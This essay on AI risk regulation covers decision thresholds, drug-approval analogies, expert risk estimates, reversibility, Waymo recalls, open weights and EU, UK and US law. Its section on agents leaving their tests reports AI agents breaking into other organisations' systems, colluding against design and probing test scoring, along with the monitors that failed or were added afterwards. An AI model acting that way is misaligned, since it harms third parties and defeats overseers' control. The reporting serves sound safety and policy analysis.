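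Kaivanto thinks sandboxes work because they keep a product in the amber zone while the regulator and the company learn. The trial produces better evidence, and its limited scale keeps a wrongful permission from doing extreme harm. But a small scale isn't enough by itself, because it can shrink the harm from both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose a health service wants an AI system to approve repeat prescriptions. Nationwide, wrongly permitting it would injure 1,000 people, and wrongly banning it would slow the service enough to do as much harm as 10 injuries. If the health service tries the system on 1% of its patients, the figures fall to 10 and 0.1, but the ratio is still 100.

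Supervision lowers the ratio. If pharmacists check the system's decisions during the trial and catch 95% of its errors, a wrongful permission injures 0.5 people on average, and the ratio drops to five. With even odds and a *d′* of 1, the cutoff rises from −4.1 to −1.1, so about 13% of harmless systems would pass instead of almost none. Blocking the trial would also deprive the health service of anything it might have learned from it, which lowers the ratio further.

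Kaivanto doesn't think sandboxes suit general-purpose models. The prescription system has one job, so the regulator can list what might go wrong. A frontier model has careful, careless and malicious users, who may combine it with other tools in unforeseen ways. If people can run it on their own computers, it also spreads easily across borders. The regulator therefore can't list the possible harms or the measures it might take against them, and without those lists it can't estimate the costs. Kaivanto would still allow a sandbox for a *particular use* of such a model.

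This is a fair objection to sandboxes for frontier models, but it also applies to the cost-ratio rule, because nobody can calculate the right cutoff without being able to list the harms. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by asking a narrower question, such as whether a developer should publish a model's weights given the danger of biological weapons. That decision requires only a rough idea of two costs, but it wouldn't show that the model was safe in other respects.

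### The right strictness for each disease

Drug regulators face the same problem, with much better data. By convention, trials are designed so that a useless drug has less than a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that limit should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. The best limit for pancreatic cancer was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the convention.

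An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets out the method in detail, with slightly different figures. A wrongful permission here means approving a useless drug that has side effects, and a wrongful ban means rejecting a drug that works. (Statisticians call the wrongful permission a type I error in this case, but in Kaivanto's model the type I error is the wrongful ban, because he starts from the hypothesis that the system is harmless.) Montazerhodjat and Lo rated the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using deaths and years of disability among the people who have it. They rated the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07 on the same scale. They also counted the harm to volunteers who take a useless drug during the trial, and the harm to other patients when a larger trial delays a drug that works.

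| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The formula for Kaivanto's cutoff reproduces these results. A high score now means that the drug seems to work, so the regulator approves above the cutoff and the cost ratio is turned upside down. A trial with 1,027 patients in each half has a *d′* of about 2.8 for the size of effect that Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed. At even odds, the cutoff for pancreatic cancer is therefore

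2.83/2 + ln(0.07/0.71) / 2.83 ≈ 0.6,

and a useless drug would beat that about 27% of the time.

The best threshold depends heavily on the assumption of even odds. If only one in five candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the best threshold for a trial of the same size would fall to about 14%. That is still far more lenient than 2.5%, so the conclusion holds even if the assumption is considerably wrong.

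Any standard a regulator sets implies a ratio between the seriousness of the two kinds of mistake, even if the regulator never chose one. *On the use of receiver operating characteristic curve analysis* points out that medical researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, in line with the common view that a miss is a quarter as serious. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked out what kind of disease would make the conventional 2.5% limit on false positives ideal. For a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, it would be a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied.

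American practice has begun to change. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, note that the agency no longer insists on a fixed limit for false positives when a company brings substantial earlier evidence to a trial. The company may instead propose a test of success that weighs benefits against risks. The obvious danger is that it will choose a prior that favors its product. Gelman and his colleagues want companies to state the prior openly so that outsiders can check how much the result depends on it, and FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) tells companies to justify it before the trial begins.

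By the same reasoning, an AI system that detects a deadly cancer doctors usually miss should face a lower standard of proof than one that recommends cosmetic surgery. The comparison is weaker for frontier models. Either mistake harms the patient with pancreatic cancer, who can choose to take the risk, whereas an epidemic would kill people who had never used the model. Drug regulators can also raise *d′* by recruiting more patients, but more tests of a frontier model may add little if they all leave out the same danger.

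### When experts disagree about the odds

To apply the rule to an AI catastrophe, a regulator needs a prior probability, and experts can't agree on one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

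Most estimates lie well between these. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited for comparison in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

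More discussion doesn't seem to close the gap. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger examined it together. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics, most of whom had excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%.

Track records don't settle it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked 38 short-term predictions from 2022 and found no link between forecasters' accuracy and their views on the risk of extinction. Both the experts and the star forecasters had underestimated AI. In July 2025, for instance, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the star forecasters had given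 only a 2.3% chance.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other sees future AI as an agent that may resist. The least worried were the least familiar with ideas from safety research, such as *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. Field suggests teaching these concepts more widely. That may help, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Also, only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

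Fortunately, a regulator doesn't always need to know who is right. Consider a precaution that would remove the whole danger, and compare its cost with the loss from a catastrophe. At a 20% risk, the precaution is worthwhile if the loss is more than five times its cost. At 0.12%, the loss has to be more than about 830 times its cost. Both groups should therefore accept any precaution cheaper than 1/830 of the loss, and both should reject any that costs more than a fifth of it. They have something to argue about only in between. (A precaution that removed just a tenth of the danger would have to be ten times cheaper to pass the same tests.)

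In that middle range, a regulator who cannot decide whom to believe might average the two estimates. The average is about 10%, or 2% if the regulator gives the skeptics nine times as much weight. If failing to intervene when necessary is 100 times as bad as intervening needlessly, either figure justifies intervention. Skeptics can reasonably complain that averaging gives the most influence to whoever names the highest number.

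### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The complaint is stronger when the feared loss has no clear upper limit. Suppose somebody claims that a new spelling checker has a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 0.8 lives. If we also count ten trillion people who would otherwise be born in the future, the expected loss rises to about 1,000 lives, and the regulator should apparently ban the spelling checker. Yet nobody has any reason to think the chance is one in ten billion rather than one in ten trillion, so the ban would be based on an invented number.

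One remedy is to ignore any risk below some minimum probability, which lawyers and philosophers call the *de minimis* principle. This gives companies a reason to split a risk into pieces, since a thousand products that each carry a one-in-a-billion risk together carry a risk of about one in a million. Kaivanto thinks it is a mistake to base the threshold on probability alone, and uses his model to derive a threshold that also depends on the losses at stake and the quality of the evidence. His version is more consistent, but it doesn't block the spelling-checker argument, because the threshold falls as the imagined loss grows.

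A better remedy is to ask where the probability came from. Gardiner's condition that a threat be realistic would exclude the spelling checker, since nobody can describe how it would kill anyone. The regulator should also consider enormous possible benefits. If it counts a one-in-ten-billion chance that a product will cause extinction, it should also count an equal chance that the product will prevent extinction, and a company could always come up with some way its product might do so.

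These remedies leave the main worries about AI in place, because the experts who worry give probabilities far higher than one in ten billion. Even the skeptics' 0.12% is about one in 800, which is far too high to dismiss. A regulator who distrusts any calculation about extinction can start from smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The star forecasters put it at 70%.

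The difficulty remains for decisions about a single model. A release that added a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 100 million people would mean 1,000 expected deaths, which is serious if the estimate is sound. But testers would struggle to distinguish that chance from one in ten million, which would mean ten expected deaths. A regulator would therefore do better to rely on tests of whether the model can help with a necessary step toward the disaster.

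### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people will refuse to weigh the two mistakes against each other because they hold what psychologists call *protected values*, which they will not trade for any amount of something else. Someone may think, for example, that no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. In Kaivanto's rule, such a value gives one of the mistakes an infinite cost. Whatever the evidence, the regulator must then intervene if the infinite cost belongs to a wrongful permission, and must not intervene if it belongs to a wrongful ban. If both costs are infinite, their ratio is undefined and the rule gives no answer. Kaivanto attributes the clash between the strong precautionary and innovation principles to protected values, and restricts his model to finite costs.

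Many refusals of this sort are inconsistent with how people live. A father who says that nothing could justify risking his daughter's life will still drive her to a birthday party. But people often object less to the risk itself than to who has to bear it, as when a robotaxi makes its passengers safer by endangering pedestrians. A regulator can respect that objection without giving anything an infinite cost. It can first exclude the options that impose risk in an unacceptable way, much as Koopman's minimum requirements do, and then apply the cost ratio to the rest. The exclusions must leave at least one option, so they can't include a rule that nobody may ever die.

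People will still fight over the size of the losses when they are finite. Kaivanto expects interest groups to contest every number in the model, and they have good reason to when the evidence is weak. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of harm and the tests have a *d′* of 1. If a wrongful permission is ten times as bad as a wrongful ban, the regulator should block only 0.3% of harmless systems and 4% of harmful ones. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the regulator should block 96% of harmless systems and 99.7% of harmful ones. With better tests that have a *d′* of 3, the same change in the ratio raises the share of harmful systems blocked only from 77% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones from 1% to 23%. Better tests would therefore make the decision depend much less on the ratio, though they would not settle the disagreement over it.

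## Whether mistakes can be corrected after release

A dangerous system does much less harm if people notice the danger and withdraw the system within a week than if it stays in use for years. The cost-ratio rule takes the loss from wrongly permitting a system as given, but that loss depends partly on how quickly people can correct the mistake.

In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argues that taking risks makes life safer, because people who try many things make small mistakes, and what they learn protects them from large ones. He usually prefers *resilience* (learning from errors and recovering in better shape) to *anticipation* (preventing harm). According to a summary of his view on Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political thinkers, a rule that makes everyone follow the practice that now looks safest stops them from finding a safer one.

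In 1979, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, Wildavsky wrote a letter titled *Trial Without Error*, denying that the accident refuted him. He said accidents happen because risk is part of life. The accident fits his theory fairly well, since the containment building held and the industry learned a good deal from the failure.

Advocates of caution answer that trial and error works only if people survive the error and can still change course. Wildavsky accepted this limit. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) describe a situation so precarious that "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe", and conclude that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which AI systems pose this kind of danger.

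In 1980 David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University in England, described a dilemma about controlling technology. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on it for them to change it easily. A hospital can drop an AI system for sorting emergency patients after a month's trial, but after five years it may have let the specialist nurses go and designed its wards around the software. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

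Collingridge wanted people to introduce new technologies gradually, keep the designs flexible and limit the damage from errors. He did not conclude that governments should ban new technologies until they understand them. The hospital could follow his advice by keeping some of its nurses in practice.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed irreversible decisions, using the development of wild land as their main example. A developer who waits can still build on a valley next year, but nobody can easily restore the valley once it is built on. Arrow and Fisher showed that waiting can be right even when building has a positive expected value, because it leaves both options open until people know more. Economists call the benefit of keeping those options open *quasi-option value*.

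Suppose a regulator can release an AI system now or wait one period. A harmless system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and a harmful one causes an irreversible loss of 100. Waiting reveals which kind it is, so the regulator can then release it only if it is harmless. If *p* is the chance that it is harmful, the expected values are

release now: 20 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*

wait: 10 × (1 − *p*).

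Releasing now has a positive expected value if *p* is below 16.7%, but waiting is better if *p* is above 9.1%. At 12%, for example, releasing now has an expected value of 5.6, compared with 8.8 for waiting. A regulator who asked only whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks would wrongly go ahead in that case.

The case for waiting is weaker if people can correct a mistaken release. Suppose a harmless system would bring a benefit of 10 during the wait, and a harmful one would cause a loss of only 10 before the regulator withdrew it. Releasing now is then better than waiting if the chance of harm is below 50%. In general, the break-even chance is *b* / (*b* + *L*), where *b* is the benefit that a harmless system would bring during the wait and *L* is the loss from a harmful one.

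The answer also changes if the regulator would learn nothing by waiting. It would then face the same odds a period later, having lost a period of benefits, so it should either release the system now or never release it.

| Loss from a harmful system | What waiting reveals | Release now if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100, irreversible | Whether the system is harmful | 9.1% |
| 10, then withdrawal | Whether the system is harmful | 50% |
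| 100, irreversible | Nothing | 16.7% |

Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what people will learn from it. If people learn mostly by using a technology, as supporters of permissionless innovation think, many delays belong in the last row unless they include a small trial.

Expecting to learn more later can justify either more or less caution now, as Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000. They considered damage that builds up with use, like that from greenhouse gases. People have a reason to be *less* careful now, because they can cut back sharply if the news is bad, and a reason to be more careful, because bad news would be worse if they had already done a lot of damage. Which reason is stronger depends on their attitudes to risk. The reason to be less careful disappears if cutting back later would do no good, so the argument for waiting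 is strongest when a single release could cause the whole loss.

### Recalling a robotaxi

Robotaxi mistakes can largely be corrected after release. Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

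Waymo decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began updating the software on June 16, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the new version. That was 42 days after the Bay Area incidents and 79 days after the first one in Phoenix. Because Waymo owns all the cars, the repair didn't depend on individual owners taking them to a garage.

A fast update is useful only if it works, and the freeway problem returned. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways over a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and announced another recall over closed lanes, a problem it could not yet fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. With a second recall the same day, over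 cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The school-bus fault has lasted longer. Some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that Waymo sent a fix to all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, and knew of no collisions. But the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents for the federal government, is examining school-bus incidents that occurred in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate in November 2026, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened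 after the fix.

These recalls suggest that being able to restrict a fleet matters more than being able to repair it. Waymo took weeks to change how its cars behave in construction zones, and the change was not enough, but it could keep every car off the freeway within a day. A company that had sold the cars to the public could do the same only if it had kept remote control over where they drive.

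Withdrawing permission also can't undo harm the cars have already caused. A car that enters a construction zone at speed could kill a worker before anyone withdraws its permission. The robotaxi case favors trial and error because each crash harms only a few people, and the company and the regulator can respond before there are many crashes. If a shared flaw struck the whole fleet in one evening, they would have no time to respond.

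### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a frontier model on its own servers has even more control than Waymo. It can add a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model, and changes to the model reach every user at once. If the developer publishes the weights, it gives up these powers. It can ask websites to remove their copies and can publish a safer version, but it cannot delete the files that people have already downloaded, so anyone who prefers the dangerous version can keep it. People with modest technical skill can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

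The two-period example can include both kinds of release. Suppose that a harmless model brings 10 per period if its weights are public, but only 8 if the developer hosts it, because outsiders cannot adapt it freely. If the hosted model turns out to be harmful, the developer withdraws it after a loss of 10. If it turns out to be harmless, the developer publishes the weights in the second period. Hosting first is then worth

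18 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*.

Publishing a model at once is better than hosting it first only if the chance of harm is below about 2%, and keeping it off the market for a period is better only if the chance is above 44%. Between those figures, the developer should host the model first, because being able to reverse the decision is well worth a temporary loss of openness.

The example assumes that a period of hosted use reveals the danger. That may not be true if the host's filters stop the requests that would have revealed it. The developer would need to let trusted testers use the model without the filters and retrain it as a malicious user might.

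Publishing a model's weights is not always a serious mistake. If equally capable weights are already available, another set adds little danger. Defenders can also use open models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. These arguments are stronger for a model behind the frontier than for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, since nobody can withdraw that model if the tests missed a danger.

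### When agents left their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. The models were working as *agents*, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers remove some safeguards in such tests to find out what a model can do. The incidents are therefore evidence about how well the companies supervise models they run themselves, whose mistakes should be the easiest to correct.

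METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the larger case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated with one another although the company meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

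OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face. An internal team noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on June 27 led staff to suspicious activity, and they decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had by then detected and contained the intrusion itself.

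OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found three incidents in July and a fourth in August in which Claude models had gained access to real systems belonging to others. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The oldest incident, from January, had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched some 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

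Arguably, this was successful trial and error. The agents pursued narrow goals, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Both companies published their findings and brought in outside investigators. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot", and Wildavsky would hope for an early mistake to provide a warning while doing limited damage.

But a mistake can have limited consequences even if nobody catches it in time. The failures in these five cases were survivable, but oversight did fail. In each case, the company running the test did not stop its models before they entered somebody else's system. Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. One of its models did stop when it recognized that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the situation, the model usually continued the attack.

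The harm caused by noticing a mistake late depends on how the harm grows. If an agent damaged ten computers a day, a week's delay would mean 70 damaged computers. If an agent instead copied itself and the number of copies doubled every six hours, there would be 16 after a day and more than 268 million after a week, provided it could find enough computers. A company that noticed after a week could still correct the first kind of mistake, but it would be far too late to correct the second.

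### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused two weeks of training for models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack, which it could do because it had never published them.

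Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. It paused security tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with a system that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to keep such tests off the internet by default and to check beforehand that each task has a solution, since agents are more likely to go out of bounds when a task is impossible. These changes were separate from the lawsuits and official investigations that followed.

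The new defenses would probably have helped. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but a monitor should do well on an incident its designers have already studied. Anthropic found that its live blocking system reliably catches the behavior seen in the company's own incidents. But a different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because, based on the model's written reasoning, it judged that nothing real was at stake.

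Newer models have improved but are still not reliable. In a simulation based on that incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models about 30% of the time. As with Waymo's school-bus update, only further experience will show whether the fixes work in situations that nobody has tested.

### Preparing for mistakes that nobody can undo

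Better supervision at two companies does not affect models that other people control. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defenses that includes more than making models behave well. They call resilience the most neglected part of that set today and argue that it must become central.

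Kapoor and colleagues extend the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that compares AI to electricity and the internet. On this view, people and organizations limit how fast a technology changes society, which gives them time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, as in resistance to self-driving cars.

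Unlike restrictions on a particular model, resilience works no matter who made the model. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better protected whether an attack comes from an American model, a Chinese model or a human criminal. Resilience also works after somebody has published the weights of a dangerous model, when it is too late to restrict them.

In the two-period example, resilience reduces the loss from a harmful system. If better backups and faster repairs cut that loss from 100 to 25, releasing now is better than waiting until the chance of harm reaches about 29%, up from 9.1%. Resilience can therefore justify earlier release, which gives people who favor permission by default one reason to pay for resilience.

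A developer earns the income from a model, but hospitals, power companies and city governments buy most of the defenses against its misuse, and they may need years to install them. Resilience is also little use against a disaster that destroys the institutions people would need for recovery, so it cannot replace restrictions on systems that might cause such a disaster.

Delay can also be worthwhile when it reveals nothing about the system, because it gives a country time to build resilience. Suppose a country can use a one-period delay to cut the possible loss from 100 to 25. At a 20% chance of harm, releasing the system now has an expected value of −4, while preparing first and releasing it a period later has an expected value of 3. Waiting is the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 12% and 29%, provided the country actually uses the time to prepare.

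## What laws and developers require in practice

Few AI laws set a limit on risk. Most leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable and to explain their decision. These laws differ in who checks the explanation and in what happens when little evidence supports it.

### Acceptable risk under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and leaves most systems alone. In between are "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, help decide who receives welfare payments or control part of a power grid. Their safety standard is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which requires providers to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them, throughout the system's life. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

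The article does not specify who judges the risk or what level of risk is acceptable. Providers must test their systems before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. This is the closest the article comes to a standard of proof, and providers largely choose the thresholds themselves. The maker of a hiring tool might require 95% confidence that the tool's rejection rate for qualified women is at most two percentage points higher than for qualified men. A competitor might settle for 80% confidence and five points. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act contains no numerical limits for such harms, and expects standards bodies and regulators to work them out over time.

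While the Act was still a draft, lawyers argued about how much cost should count. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traced the phrase to European law on medical devices, which defines it as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The proposal omitted that definition. In 2010 the Commission had objected to a medical device standard that treated "as far as possible" like ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and the European edition of the standard then excluded "economic considerations".

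Medical device certifiers complained that nobody knew "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants told manufacturers to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art precautions as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a rule nobody could follow literally had encouraged companies to hide their reasoning. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have required reasonable risk reduction and let providers weigh costs openly.

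The final Act contains neither version. It requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Suppose a company sells software that helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to treat first. An extra check would prevent €1 million of harm a year but cost €2 million a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the company leave it out. ALARP would require the check if the regulator makes companies spend up to three times the benefit. If "technically feasible" has its ordinary meaning, the Act would require the check even if it cost €50 million a year.

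Teichmann reads the provision as close to ALARP, which would let a provider stop once further precautions were grossly disproportionate. Some of the wording supports this reading. Article 9 asks for "an appropriate balance" in how providers carry out their measures, and it covers only risks that they can "reasonably" reduce through design or technical information. But the final text omits the explicit test of reasonableness for residual risk that the Parliament proposed. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the Act for lacking any risk-benefit analysis. Without one, a provider has no clear way to argue that a system should be allowed more risk because it saves lives.

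The ALARP reading is more workable, because a literal reading gives providers no point at which they can stop reducing risk. But the article covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce, so it seems to exclude a danger that nobody knows how to reduce, however large. A regulator would presumably reply that the system's overall risk was unacceptable, though the text makes that harder to argue than it should be.

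The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Once the duties apply, Article 9 will work as a good-enough standard with the burden of proof on the provider, who may not sell a system before testing it and judging its risk acceptable.

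### A safety margin for general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, for example by recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what the code requires for models with systemic risk.

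For each major risk, such as help with biological weapons, the company defines a series of tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, so the company has to plan ahead for a more dangerous model. The company then estimates the risk, either as a probability or with a word such as "moderate", adds a safety margin, and compares the result with its own criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. Before release, it also sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions that would invalidate the justification.

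The safety margin has to allow for the chance that the model will improve after testing, that the testers missed some of its abilities, or that users will get around its safeguards. Suppose a model reaches a company's next tier when 20% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task with its help. In a trial, 12% succeed. The company thinks that better prompts could add five percentage points and new tools another five, for a total of 22%, so it treats the model as having reached the tier. If it had allowed only three points for each, the total would have been 18%, and it could have released the model with its existing safeguards.

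The code also endorses the precautionary principle, particularly where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. Companies should therefore consider where trends in research and use are leading when they decide which risks to examine. A more permissive provision exempts a company from protecting a model's weights from theft if somebody has already published the weights of a more capable model, presumably because a thief would gain little.

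Of the laws and official codes discussed here, this one comes closest to erring toward caution. The company bears the burden of proof, and weak evidence is a reason for a wider margin. But the company still sets its own target, and how strict that target is depends on how closely the AI Office examines the reports. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A small staff with hundreds of reports to read would have to accept most companies' claims without checking them.

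### A legal standard for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a much clearer target. The government must publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim is a positive risk balance, but the principles must pursue the first as well.

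The Act sets a good-enough standard, though with a demanding comparison. It doesn't put a number on the standard of proof, and the government proposes to judge cars mainly by how they drive. To get authorization, a company must convince the government that its car can drive itself safely and legally. If the evidence is too weak, the default is cautious, and a person must remain responsible for the driving. The company can then keep collecting miles with a driver on board, so a wrongful refusal does less harm than a complete ban would.

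### American laws that require a plan

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, but neither sets a maximum level of risk. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

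SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, so a developer that thought a 1% yearly chance was acceptable could put that in its framework.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A court can tell whether a company kept a promise to stop at a particular threshold, but a company can hardly break a promise only to consider appropriate measures. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this incentive, because customers and journalists can compare them.

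SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025 would both have forbidden the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Neither limit became law. The laws that the two states did enact regulate process instead, and by default they allow a developer with poor evidence to go ahead, provided that it discloses what it did. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

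The federal government's approach is harder to classify. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any intention to license them. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

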